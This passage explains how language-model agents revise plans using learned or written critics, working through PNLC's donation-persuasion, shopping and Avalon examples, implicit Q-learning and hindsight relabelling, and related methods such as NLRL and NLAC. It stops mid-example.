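# Language-model agents that propose goals and revise their plans with a critic's feedback

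## Agents, goals, critics and value functions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions over several steps and receives the result of each one before choosing the next. Such agents shop on websites, write code, play games and hold conversations to achieve a goal. Many write a short plan before they act. In some designs, a second component, called the critic, assesses the plan's likely consequences, and the agent uses this assessment to revise the plan, so that mistakes can be caught before it acts.

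In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) gave an agent the task of persuading a donor to give up to two dollars to the charity Save the Children. The donor was another language model, instructed to be sceptical of charities. In one conversation, the agent had described the food and shelter the charity provides, and the donor had replied that donations are a waste of money. The agent's draft plan for its next turn was to talk about the charity's accomplishments so that the donor would see it more positively.

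The critic scored two imagined futures for this draft. It gave 0.11 to the donor becoming intrigued and wanting to learn more, and 0.58 to the donor remaining unconvinced and giving nothing. The scores need not add up to one because the critic scores each future separately and the conversation could go other ways. The agent's prompt then included these forecasts and an instruction to decide whether the draft would succeed and, if not, to diagnose a possible reason and write a new plan. The new plan was to address the donor's scepticism with financial accountability reports or third-party endorsements. The published example does not state the diagnosis, but it implies that more praise would not answer a doubt about where the money goes. The example ends with the revised plan, so it does not show whether the donor gave any money.

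### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose an action. The donor's real opinions are hidden, so Hong and colleagues define the state as the whole conversation so far. In their set-up, an *action* consists of a *thought*, which is a short statement of strategy ("address their skepticism") that the donor doesn't see, and an environment action, which is the message the agent sends to the donor.

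A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened, such as the size of a donation. In many tasks it stays at zero until the end. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually with some randomness. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away.

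A *value function* estimates the return to expect, on average, from a given state. The version that also takes the next action as an input is the Q-function, written Q(s, a), and it is the more useful one for judging plans, since it can compare two things that the agent might do from the same position. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

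Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over the possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the best action in the next state.

A two-step example with invented numbers illustrates the equation. Suppose a donation gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the conversation ends once the agent has asked for money. Asking immediately succeeds 20% of the time, so its value is 0.2. The agent can instead answer the donor's doubt first, which gives no immediate reward. The answer reassures the donor 60% of the time; otherwise the donor leaves. A reassured donor gives half the time when asked, so the reassured state has a value of 0.5. Answering first therefore has a value of 0 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.27, which is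 higher than the value of asking immediately. If γ were 0.5, answering first would have a value of 0.15, and asking immediately would be better.

In practice the agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate values from experience. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 at the far end, again with γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero. After the first run, only the last square's forward move has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. Each later run carries information about the reward back one more square, so the second run gives the middle square 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the third gives the first square 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

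### Actors, critics and recorded data

Researchers paired decision-makers with judges long before language models existed. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) sets out the standard usage, in which the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is the value function. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the classical arrangement, in which the system estimates both at the same time while it interacts with its environment. In the donation agent, by contrast, the language model receives the critic's numbers only as text in a prompt, and the critic never changes the model's parameters. People who build language-model agents now also use "critic" more broadly, for any model that judges a proposed thought or action, including one that writes its judgement (a *critique*) in prose and has no learned value function.

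A learned critic can be trained online or offline. In online learning, the system repeatedly acts, observes what happens and updates. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline kind as learning from previously collected data without gathering more. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring existing data: new interaction can be expensive, as in robotics, or dangerous, as in driving and healthcare. Similar concerns apply to conversation, where an agent learning tact online could make thousands of clumsy appeals to real donors.

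Logged data works well with the Bellman equation because each record needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. But a log contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took. An online learner can try such an action and observe the result, whereas an offline critic has to extrapolate and has no data to correct its errors.

### Two uses of a goal

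Much of reinforcement learning uses "goal" in its ordinary sense, as something an agent pursues and succeeds by reaching. *Reinforcement Learning* describes agents in the video game Minecraft that receive instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". No simple test of the game's state shows whether an agent has done this, so the developers trained a model on videos paired with text to score how well the latest frames match the instruction. They used that score as the reward.

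Hong and colleagues use "goal" to mean an imagined outcome, put into words so that the critic can score it. A goal can therefore be an outcome the agent should avoid, such as "Donor remains unconvinced and does not decide to donate" or, for a shopping agent, a page of products whose prices are too high. The critic scores goals with a *goal-conditioned value function*, which takes the goal as an extra input. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0 and the discount factor γ is 1, the value is the probability of reaching the goal. A γ below 1 lowers the value of goals that take longer to reach.

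An agent could use the same function either to pick the action that scores highest on a goal it wants, or to review the scores of several good and bad outcomes and reconsider. Hong and colleagues chose the second use, hypothesizing that a language model writes a better plan once it has some indication of what may go wrong.

### Refinement, selection and search

One way to use a critic is *refinement*, in which the agent rewrites a thought or action after a critique. This can produce something that was in no earlier draft, but it can also spoil a sound one. In *selection*, the agent writes several drafts, such as five different appeals, and keeps the one the critic scores highest without rewriting any, so the result can be no better than the best draft. In *search*, the system simulates an appeal, the donor's reply and the next appeal, and follows the promising branches for several turns before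 it chooses a message.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of refinement, selection and search on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. (From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).) On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 7.3% with a single direct answer. It solved 27% with up to ten rounds of refinement, in which it received a reliable signal whenever its equation was wrong. Taking the best of 100 step-by-step attempts, which amounts to selection by a perfect judge, raised the share to 49%. Search solved 74%, with GPT-4 judging the partial solutions and the program keeping the best five at each step.

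That ranking changed when the task was to write a coherent passage whose four paragraphs had to end in four given sentences. Refinement raised the average coherence score from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for search, and refining the output of the search gave 7.91. GPT-4 did the scoring, so small gaps deserve little weight. The ranking probably changed because a clumsy paragraph can usually be repaired, whereas about 60% of the step-by-step attempts at the Game of 24 could no longer succeed after their first step.

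### Where the methods came from

Writing a thought before an action became a standard technique with *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues added free text to the actions an agent can take. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the agent's context and informs the next choice. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct's success rate beat those of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online store. But no component checked the thoughts. In a hand-labelled sample of failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, 47% were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic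 Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for ReAct's gains. It attributed performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and found that even substituting synonyms in the examples could lower performance.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it in writing and revised it, for up to four rounds and with no training. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without feedback. The method gained almost nothing in mathematics because the model seldom found its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that "everything looks good". Gains in mathematics rose above five points when the model could learn from an outside source that an answer was wrong.

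In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied written feedback to whole attempts at a task. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which the actor keeps in memory for its next attempt. With ReAct as the actor, this method completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks in up to twelve trials, with the game reset before each one. An agent asking for donations can't reset the conversation in this way after a donor refuses. The design is still used where attempts are easy to repeat. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a ReAct actor with a Reflexion memory of at most three reflections.

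Tree search moved the extra attempts into the planning stage. *Tree of Thoughts* searched over thoughts alone. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) extended the search to real actions and their results. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from Go programs, which divides its effort between branches that look good and branches it has seldom visited. On WebShop the system scored 75.9, while the best of the same number of ReAct attempts scored 59.1. The search took a lot of computation. On HotpotQA it used up to 50 trajectories per question, and about 173,000 tokens (word fragments) on a typical success. The method also makes the strong assumption that the environment can return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible.

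These searches relied on the language model itself as the judge, with a prompt but no training on how such tasks turn out. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scores from their value function, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 0.63 to 0.37. The model's mistakes could also rule out the right answer. In the crossword experiments of Yao and colleagues, it sometimes judged a correct grid impossible. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda". The donation agent's critic is one response to these problems. It is a small value function that learns from recorded conversations, so it needs neither repeat attempts nor simulation when the agent makes a decision.

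### Two questions about any critic

A critic can be tested for accuracy and for whether its feedback helps the agent. Testing the accuracy of a forecast such as 0.58 means checking whether events with that score happen about 58 times in 100, a property called *calibration*. For plans with known answers, the test is whether the critic accepts the correct plans and rejects the faulty ones. Finding out whether the critique helps requires comparing the agent's performance with and without the critic.

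Whether the forecast is accurate and whether it improves the appeal are separate questions. The forecast of 0.58 might be accurate but useless if the model had no better appeal to offer. It might also be badly wrong and still lead to a better appeal, if the improvement came from the instruction to look for a reason for failure and almost any discouraging number would have had the same effect. Larger donations would therefore not show that the forecasts were accurate.

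## How an agent revises a plan by scoring imagined outcomes

The donation agent uses Planning with a Natural Language Critic (PNLC), a method Hong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its critic has two parts. A language model names a few things that might happen if the agent follows its draft plan, and a small neural network estimates how likely each one is. Only the network needs training, which happens beforehand on recorded attempts at the same task. The method therefore also suits models such as GPT-4, which the researchers could query but not retrain in this way.

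### From recorded attempts to training samples

The recorded attempts can be poor, because Hong and colleagues require only that they show a variety of strategies, including wrong ones. For the donation task, they had GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, hold 2,500 conversations with the simulated donor. It raised an average of $0.21 out of a possible $2.

They also built critics for two other tasks, WebShop and Avalon. In WebShop, the simulated store, GPT-3.5 again supplied the attempts, this time at nearly 12,000 shopping instructions. Avalon is a game of hidden roles in which three good players try to complete missions and two evil players try to stop them. The agent plays Merlin, a good player who knows which players are evil. Merlin has to steer the others discreetly, because the evil side wins if it identifies and assassinates him. The Avalon records came from 2,500 games in which a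 simple Merlin won 21.4% of the time.

Each recorded step contains a state s, a thought a and the next state s′. Before PNLC trains its network on these steps, a language model condenses the history into a summary of whatever matters for choosing the next strategy. In one summary from the donation task, the persuader appealed to the charity's credibility and the other person seemed to respond well. GPT-3, an older, inexpensive model, then turns the summary and the thought into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The network receives only these numbers, so it cannot use anything the summary left out.

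The network's input also excludes the message the agent sent. Hong and colleagues regard the thought as an abstraction that keeps what matters for planning and drops irrelevant differences in wording. This leaves the network with much less to learn, but a tactful message and a clumsy one get the same score if they come from the same thought.

For the last ingredient, the goal g, PNLC picks a random later state from the same attempt and treats it as what the agent was trying to reach. A ten-turn conversation contains 45 pairs of an earlier and a later turn, so even one that ended without a donation provides many examples of how a conversation reaches a given state, such as a donor's first doubt or final refusal. This is a form of *hindsight relabelling*. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) identifies Hindsight Experience Replay, from 2017, as the most common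 version. With that method, a robot that misses its target can still learn how to reach the place where it ended up.

The network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units each for shopping and 128 each for the other two tasks. Its published training settings are 5,000 updates on batches of 32 samples.

### The two loss functions

PNLC trains the network with a version of implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed for fixed sets of records. The Bellman equation takes a maximum over the next actions. With recorded data, that maximum often falls on an action that nobody tried and whose value the network overestimates. Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem because it never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It learns two functions side by side: Q(s, a, g) scores a thought, and V(s, g) scores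 a state. With goals added, the quantities that training minimises are:

L_Q = E[ (r(s, g) + γ V(s′, g) − Q(s, a, g))² ]

L_V = E[ ℓ( Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g) ) ]

The reward r(s, g) is 1 if s is the goal state and 0 otherwise. E is now an average over the training samples. PNLC sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. The first loss trains Q to approach the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, as in the Bellman equation, but with V in place of the maximum.

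The function ℓ in the second loss is the *expectile loss*. For an error u, it equals τu² when u is positive or zero and (1 − τ)u² when u is negative, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally, and V settles at the average score of the recorded thoughts. PNLC uses τ = 0.8, so a V that is too low adds four times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount, and V settles above the average. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as τ approaches 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes values of τ above 0.5 as approximating the value of better-than-average actions still within the data.

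Kostrikov and colleagues considered a simpler design, a single function with an expectile loss, but rejected it because a high value might then reflect luck. If one donor in the records happened to be generous, the thought just before the gift would get a high value. Using two functions confines the optimism to the agent's choice of thought. The first loss uses ordinary squared error, so it averages over the different ways a donor might reply.

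This example of one round of learning uses invented numbers. The goal is for the donor to give money, and the recorded thought is to answer the donor's doubt, which leads to state s′. In the records, two different thoughts follow s′ equally often, and their current Q-scores for this goal are 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose V(s′, g) starts at their average, 0.6. The errors are then +0.2 and −0.2, but the positive error has four times the weight, so V rises. It stops at 0.72, where the weighted errors are equal in size: 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.72) = 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.4) = 0.064.

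The first loss then uses this value to set the target for answering the doubt. The donor has not given anything yet, so the reward is 0 and the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.72 ≈ 0.713. If the current estimate is 0.600, a step that closes a tenth of the gap raises it to about 0.611. In a real network, all inputs share the weights that each step changes, so the scores of similar thoughts change too.

### What the scores mean

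According to Hong and colleagues, a fully trained Q should predict the likelihood of reaching the goal. An illustration in their introduction shows the scores as percentages, with a 40% chance that the user feels assured and a 30% chance that the user finds the agent too vague to trust. Several features of the training make it harder to interpret the scores as probabilities.

Discounting affects the score least. Over a ten-turn conversation, it lowers the score by at most a tenth, because an outcome certain to happen ten steps later scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

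The expectile has a larger effect, and it exaggerates the likelihood of bad outcomes. Using an above-average V amounts to assuming that the agent will go on to choose thoughts that make the goal likely. This is reasonable when the goal is a donation, but not when it is a refusal, which the agent would try to avoid. In the example above, suppose that the two follow-up thoughts lead to a refusal with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, the complements of their chances of a donation. V for refusal then settles at 0.52, and the score for answering the doubt approaches 0.515, although an agent that picked the better follow-up would face only a 20% risk of refusal. The scores for donation and refusal now add up to about 1.23, even though exactly one of the two will happen. The exaggeration can build up over several steps, because V enters the calculation again at each one.

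The meaning of a score also depends on whether an attempt ends when it reaches the goal. If it does, the agent can collect the reward only once, and the score lies between 0 and 1. If the attempt continues and later states also count as the goal, the rewards add up. For example, if the goal is an unconvinced donor, a donor who stayed unconvinced for three turns would produce a score of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. This cannot happen in the formal set-up, because a state is the whole history and a history never repeats. But the network has only a summary of each turn to tell the turns apart, and the summaries of two successive turns can be almost identical.

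*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) examines what such a function measures. Eysenbach and colleagues show that when states are separate and countable, it can be read as a scaled probability of future states. In continuous spaces with some randomness, the chance of hitting any goal exactly is zero, so the true value is also zero. Hindsight relabelling still gives nonzero values, but these are neither the expected reward nor a probability density, and they conclude that it is unclear what the procedure optimises. Summaries are made of words and so are technically countable, but two conversations will hardly ever produce the same summary, which puts PNLC close to the continuous case.

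The most serious complication is the choice of goals. Suppose that ten recorded conversations contain the same thought in the same state, and that at the next turn six end with a refusal and four with the donor becoming curious. If every goal comes from the same conversation's future, each sample pairs the thought with an outcome that followed it and never with one that didn't, so both scores rise to 0.99. Counterexamples appear only when training also pairs a conversation with goals from elsewhere. The table gives the scores the first loss would produce in this invented case if the reward comes on reaching the goal and the attempt stops there.

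| How training picks the goal | Score for refusal | Score for curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| From the same conversation's future | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half the time from its own future, half at random from the ten endings | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Always at random from the ten endings | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Apart from the discount, only the last row matches the real frequencies of 60% and 40%. The middle row exaggerates both but keeps them in the right order, which may be enough if the agent only has to identify the more likely outcome.

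Researchers commonly mix the two sources of goals. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for goal-conditioned learning from recorded data, defines a mixture that can include random states from the whole dataset, and *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) keeps the same approach. Random goals also help a critic combine attempts. For example, when one conversation wins a donor's trust and another turns trust into a gift, training can link the two directly only if it sometimes pairs the first with a goal from the second.

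Hong and colleagues mention only later states of the same attempt as training goals. Taken literally, this means training would never give a reward, because the reward requires the present state to be the goal and the goal always lies in the future. Presumably the present state can also serve as a goal, or the reward comes on reaching the goal. Even then, every score in a ten-turn conversation should end up at about 0.90 or higher, but the published scores range from 0.08 to 0.58. Training may also have used goals from other attempts, or the low scores may result from wording unlike anything in the training data. Hong's website links to code for a later method but not for PNLC.

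Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this kind of bias can affect hindsight relabelling in general. Their counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Every record of this action shows it reaching some place, so training scores it as a good way to reach any place, and the agent learns to choose it every time. They also proved that the bias disappears when each action has only one possible result and every goal is reachable from every starting point. An online shop comes fairly close to the first condition, because clicking a given product opens the same page each time. A donor's replies are much less predictable, so the same training may give less trustworthy scores for conversation than for shopping. Neither task meets the second condition if a state is a whole history, because an agent cannot undo what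 it has already said or clicked.

Only a comparison with actual outcomes could show whether a score of 0.58 means roughly a 58% chance. Without that comparison, it is safer to treat the number as a learned score that is probably higher when the outcome is more likely.

### From scores to a new plan

When the agent uses the trained critic, it first drafts a thought. A language model then proposes two good outcomes and two bad ones. The critic scores each outcome for the current state and the draft, and the program writes the outcomes and their scores into a prompt for the agent. The agent can then rewrite its thought once before writing its message or taking its action. Hong and colleagues found that a single rewrite was enough for good performance on their tasks.

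The process uses three prompts, and each task has its own version of them with worked examples. The *summarisation prompt* contains the history and an instruction to extract all the useful information from it, which for shopping means the actions taken and the important observations. In a sample summary, a search for a variety pack of crisps found few products that were both dairy-free and under $30, and the agent then clicked on one costing $100.

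The *goal proposal prompt* is a request for one positive or one negative future, whose form depends on the task. In the shopping task, a goal describes a page of results or a product that the agent might click. In Avalon, it describes the situation at the end of the round or soon afterwards. In the donation task, it describes how the other person reacts and how likely they are to give. One sample negative goal is that the person distrusts the persuader and feels that the appeal is only a tactic. The shopping and Avalon prompts include the agent's draft, so the proposed futures can reflect that draft's risks. In the published donation prompt, only the conversation precedes the request, although the prompt's examples are labelled as including thoughts.

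The *refinement prompt* lists the draft and the scored futures, and attributes the assessment to "a critic trained on lots of data". It then gives the instruction to diagnose and revise described earlier. The prompt sets no score threshold for rewriting, so a score of 0.58 for a bad outcome does not automatically trigger a rewrite. The language model has to decide whether the forecasts are bad enough to abandon the draft.

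In the donation example, an intrigued donor scored 0.11 and an unconvinced one 0.58, so the bad outcome was rated about five times as likely as the good one. The published example lists only these two outcomes, although the experiments used two good and two bad ones. The scores don't show why the donor would remain unconvinced, so the language model had to find the reason in the conversation, where the donor had refused once and then called donations a waste of money. The model then replaced praise for the charity's accomplishments with evidence of accountability.

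The donation agent did not copy this idea from the worked example in the refinement prompt. In that example, the agent drops a plan to explain how much a small donation can do and decides to highlight the charity's credentials and past achievements, which is close to the plan the donation agent gave up. Still, the donor's complaint was clear enough that a capable model might have changed its plan without any scores.

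In the less obvious Avalon example, the agent believes that Player 2 is evil and plans to propose a different team. The critic gives a probability of 0.08 to Player 2 agreeing to the change and 0.26 to Player 4 killing Player 3, evidently the agent's own character, in the assassination phase. The agent then reasons that accusing Player 2 would raise suspicion, and that it should support the proposed team because two missions have already succeeded. The critic rates both outcomes as unlikely, but a 26% risk of losing the game to an assassin may be too high for a plan with an 8% chance of working. The scores do not include how much each outcome matters, so the language model has to make that trade-off.

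Neither the donation scores nor the Avalon scores have to sum to one, because no step adjusts them to a fixed total. The donation scores add up to 0.69, but the remaining 0.31 is not an estimate of the chance that something else happens. The Avalon scores add up to 0.34, and both events could happen, first the change of team and later the assassination. When outcomes overlap in this way, both could receive 0.8.

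For the same reason, the agent cannot calculate the expected donation from the list. That would require outcomes that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, along with the amount raised in each. The scores work more like separate warnings and encouragements.

### Weak points of the design

The critic scores only the outcomes that the language model names. If the appeal might make the donor suspect a scam but none of the four futures mentions this, the critic gives no warning, even if the records contain many such cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's intuition about possible futures, which they say could be risky in fields such as medical diagnosis. The same gap in knowledge could cause a model both to write a bad plan and to overlook the way it fails. The published prompts generate one future at a time, with no instruction to make them different,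 so two of the four could also be nearly identical. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model to write the forecast itself.

Even when the model names an outcome, its wording may differ from that of the goals in the training data. Those goals were later states of real attempts, and a state's summary covers what the agent has done so far as well as how the other person responded. The goals proposed during use are often a single sentence about a reaction or a page of products. PNLC relies on the embeddings to match descriptions of the same outcome despite these differences. If the embedding of a short description of an angry donor is closer to those of summaries of polite refusals than to those of angry ones, the score will reflect the likelihood of a polite refusal instead of an angry one.

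Overlapping descriptions cause a further problem with wording. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* explains that hindsight relabelling usually assumes each state achieves one unique goal. But a donor who asks for more information has become curious, has not yet given anything and may still be sceptical, so at least three descriptions fit the same moment. Training on one of them gives no direct credit for the other two, and it does not enforce the rules of probability. The donor remaining unconvinced must be at least as likely as the donor remaining unconvinced *and* giving nothing, but the network could score the second higher. When the good futures on a list are detailed and the bad ones vague, some of the difference in their scores may come from the wording.

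The draft thoughts can also differ from the recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating untried actions during training, but in use the network has to score whatever GPT-4 proposes, and it was trained only on the thoughts of a weaker agent. The scores also reflect how well GPT-3.5 turned a thought into a message, so the critic may be too pessimistic if GPT-4 writes a more convincing message from the same thought. The third step of the original implicit Q-learning trains a policy that stays fairly close to the recorded actions. PNLC omits this step because the language model chooses the actions, so nothing keeps the rewritten thought close to the data.

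With a single rewrite, the agent can act on its revised plan without scoring it, so a worse plan could replace a good one. The published examples show scores only for the original drafts. The network could score the revised plan against the same four futures with little extra computation, and the agent could keep whichever version scored higher, although the same doubts about what the scores mean would apply.

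The network's size is another limit. It produces each score in one quick pass, without working through a sequence of moves. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that some value functions are too complex for critics of this type, even when training goes well. It cites decision problems whose values are P-complete to compute, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. This theoretical result concerns constructed problems, and persuading a donor may not be one of them. But it suggests that PNLC's network will be better at recognising situations like those in its records than at working out the consequences of an unfamiliar plan.

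Each task needs its own records, prompts and network, which Hong and colleagues call the most notable limitation of the method. A critic trained on donation appeals has no training data about shopping, and one trained on a simulated sceptic may not suit a real donor. Gathering records is easy when a program can play the other side thousands of times and much harder when every attempt involves a person. Hong and colleagues also leave open how good and how varied the records must be, particularly for tasks at which a simple agent performs very badly. If such an agent never persuades a donor, its records contain no successful appeals, and the critic might then give good and bad plans equally low scores for success.

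## Critics that learn to write their forecasts as text

PNLC's network cannot warn of a danger missing from its list of named outcomes or explain a low score. A critic that writes its own forecasts could in principle do both. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (NLRL; Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed building such a critic by translating the value function and the Bellman equation into words. A longer paper with the same title (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a set of training methods. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong and colleagues) then adapted the approach to learn from single recorded steps.

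### Values as descriptions

Where an ordinary value function gives a number, NLRL's *language value function* gives text:

Qᴸ(s, a) = D(possible futures after action a in state s)

Here D is a language model that describes the futures the agent's current policy could produce. The description can cover what is likely to happen, why, and how other actions compare. In the longer paper, Feng and colleagues argue that an agent given only a number has to find a better action by chance, because the number doesn't show what was wrong with the last one.

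One example is a position from Breakthrough, a small board game in which each player tries to get a pawn to the far side. White can capture a pawn and then reach the far row on its next turn, whatever Black does. Before training, a language model with 8 billion parameters rated Black as ahead and suggested a move onto a square that White's own pawn occupied. After training, it rated White as winning and gave the capture as the best move, because it would let White break through.

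The language version of the Bellman equation has the same shape as the numerical one:

Vᴸ(s) = G₁{ G₂(description of the next step, Vᴸ(s′)) }

The function G₂ replaces the plus sign and merges a description of one step with the evaluation of the state that follows. G₁ replaces the average and combines several of these merged descriptions, one for each sampled continuation, into a single evaluation. Both are language models with suitable prompts. Nothing in the equation corresponds exactly to the discount factor γ, but Feng and colleagues suggest that a summary has a similar effect if it leaves out details about the distant future.

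In the first paper, Feng and colleagues describe these equations as analogies, "not strictly derived from mathematical definitions". This matters in practice because a language model can easily make mistakes when merging two descriptions, unlike a computer adding two numbers. The longer paper contains several examples from a maze game, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as both G₁ and G₂. The agent was at position (5, 7), the goal was at (8, 6), and there were walls directly above and below the agent. Without any simulated continuations, the model wrongly concluded that no wall blocked a move down. With four continuations, it correctly noted that the wall blocked the move. But it then gave the distance to the goal as three steps, when even a path through the walls would take four, and concluded that the agent could arrive in two more. In another published response, the model evaluated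 moving up when prompted to evaluate moving down.

### Whole attempts and single steps

NLRL has two ways of producing the texts from which a critic learns. For the *language Monte Carlo estimate*, the system plays on from the same state to the end several times, and G₁ summarises what happened. The prompt for noughts and crosses includes a worked example in which X threatens to complete a diagonal, O plays elsewhere, and X completes the line and wins. The sample evaluation rates O's chances as low and points out that O could have blocked the diagonal. The prompt also contains an instruction to judge the move only by the recorded play, not by the model's own opinion of the game.

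The *language temporal-difference estimate* uses one or a few steps and then relies on the critic's existing evaluation of the state the agent has reached. In the Breakthrough experiment, the system looked four moves ahead along up to four continuations and merged the critic's evaluations of the resulting positions.

An estimate based on a whole attempt includes the real ending, so an earlier misjudgement by the critic cannot distort it. But long attempts vary a lot, and the summariser has to find the few decisions that mattered. A single step is much easier to summarise, but the estimate inherits any error in the critic's evaluation of the next state. This is a trade-off between variance and bias, though Feng and colleagues put both words in quotation marks because neither has a strict definition for text.

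An example in the first paper shows how single-step estimates carry information backwards. A robot on a four-by-four grid has to reach the nearer of two opposite corners. Each of the other two corners is three moves from both targets. After one round of updates, the evaluation of such a corner only rules out the two moves that run into the edge of the grid. By the third round, information about the targets has spread square by square to the corner, and the evaluation rates the two remaining moves as equally good. Numerical values spread backwards in the same way in the corridor example.

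A large model writes the estimates, and a smaller model, the critic, learns to reproduce them from only the state, or the state and action. Feng and colleagues used the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and falls as the critic gives higher probability to each successive word of the target text.

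The policy then improves by selection. A language model receives the current state, several candidate actions and the critic's evaluation of each. It reasons about them and picks one, and the agent's model trains on both the reasoning and the choice. For noughts and crosses, the system sampled ten moves from the agent in each position and kept the most frequent ones as candidates. Feng and colleagues added this restriction because the critic tended to generate false claims about moves it had not seen in training, which misled the selection. Offline critics have the same problem when they extrapolate to untried actions. The critic also forgot positions from only a few rounds earlier, so each round of training included evaluations from previous rounds.

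The whole-attempt method needs many games. Each round for noughts and crosses started with 512 games and added five complete games from every position and move that occurred in them. The system must be able to restart the game from any point, which is easy for noughts and crosses but impossible for a conversation with a real donor. Selection also suits games with few legal moves better than conversations, where the agent could say almost anything.

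### One model in four roles

Hong and colleagues designed NLAC to avoid both the repeated games and the comparison of every candidate. One language model fills every role, with a different prompt for each. Their main test was τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves a simulated customer by talking with them and changing records in a shop's or airline's database. The reward is 1 if the database ends up correct and the agent has broken none of the company's rules, and 0 otherwise.

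The model first acts as the agent and drafts an action, which may be a message to the customer or a command to the database. In its second role, as the *language successor model* M, it writes a short summary of what will happen afterwards, up to final success or failure. M samples from a range of possible futures, so it may write a different summary each time. The *language evaluator* E then reads k of these summaries, d₁ to d_k, and writes the critique:

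Qᴸ(s, a) ≈ E(s, a, d₁, …, d_k)

Finally, the *refinement policy* reads the critique and writes a replacement for the draft. Hong and colleagues chose refinement over selection because they found that sampling a manageable number of actions did not explore enough possibilities, whereas a critique can lead the agent to an action it would rarely have proposed. The agent can repeat the cycle, but Hong and colleagues found that one round was enough, as with PNLC.

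The experiments used only one future for each critique, so a single prompt could produce both the forecast and the evaluation. The output has two fields. "Future" contains a few sentences about one possible course of events. "Optimality" contains "Yes" or "No" and, if the answer is "No", one sentence on how to improve the action.

NLAC uses critiques to train the agent, which can then act without them, whereas the PNLC agent uses its critic at every decision.

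### A backup in words

The model's first forecasts come from general knowledge and may be wrong about a particular shop. NLAC improves them with the *language Bellman backup*, which needs only one recorded step. The model reads what happened next, forecasts the rest from there, and combines the two into one account. The critic is then trained to write this account without seeing the next step.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a customer can modify an order only once, so if the agent changes one item right away, a later request fails. Suppose, with invented details, that a customer asks for a blue kettle in place of a red one, and the agent submits the change successfully. When the customer then asks for a different lamp in the same order, the system refuses the second change.

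The critic can learn most directly from the last step, because the refusal appears in the record. The target for submitting the second change is that the system will reject it and the task will fail. A backup for the previous step then starts from the customer's request for a new lamp. The model can now forecast the refusal from that point, so the target for the agent's previous message includes both the request and its failure. One more backup brings the news to the original decision:

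- **Recorded action:** submit the kettle change.
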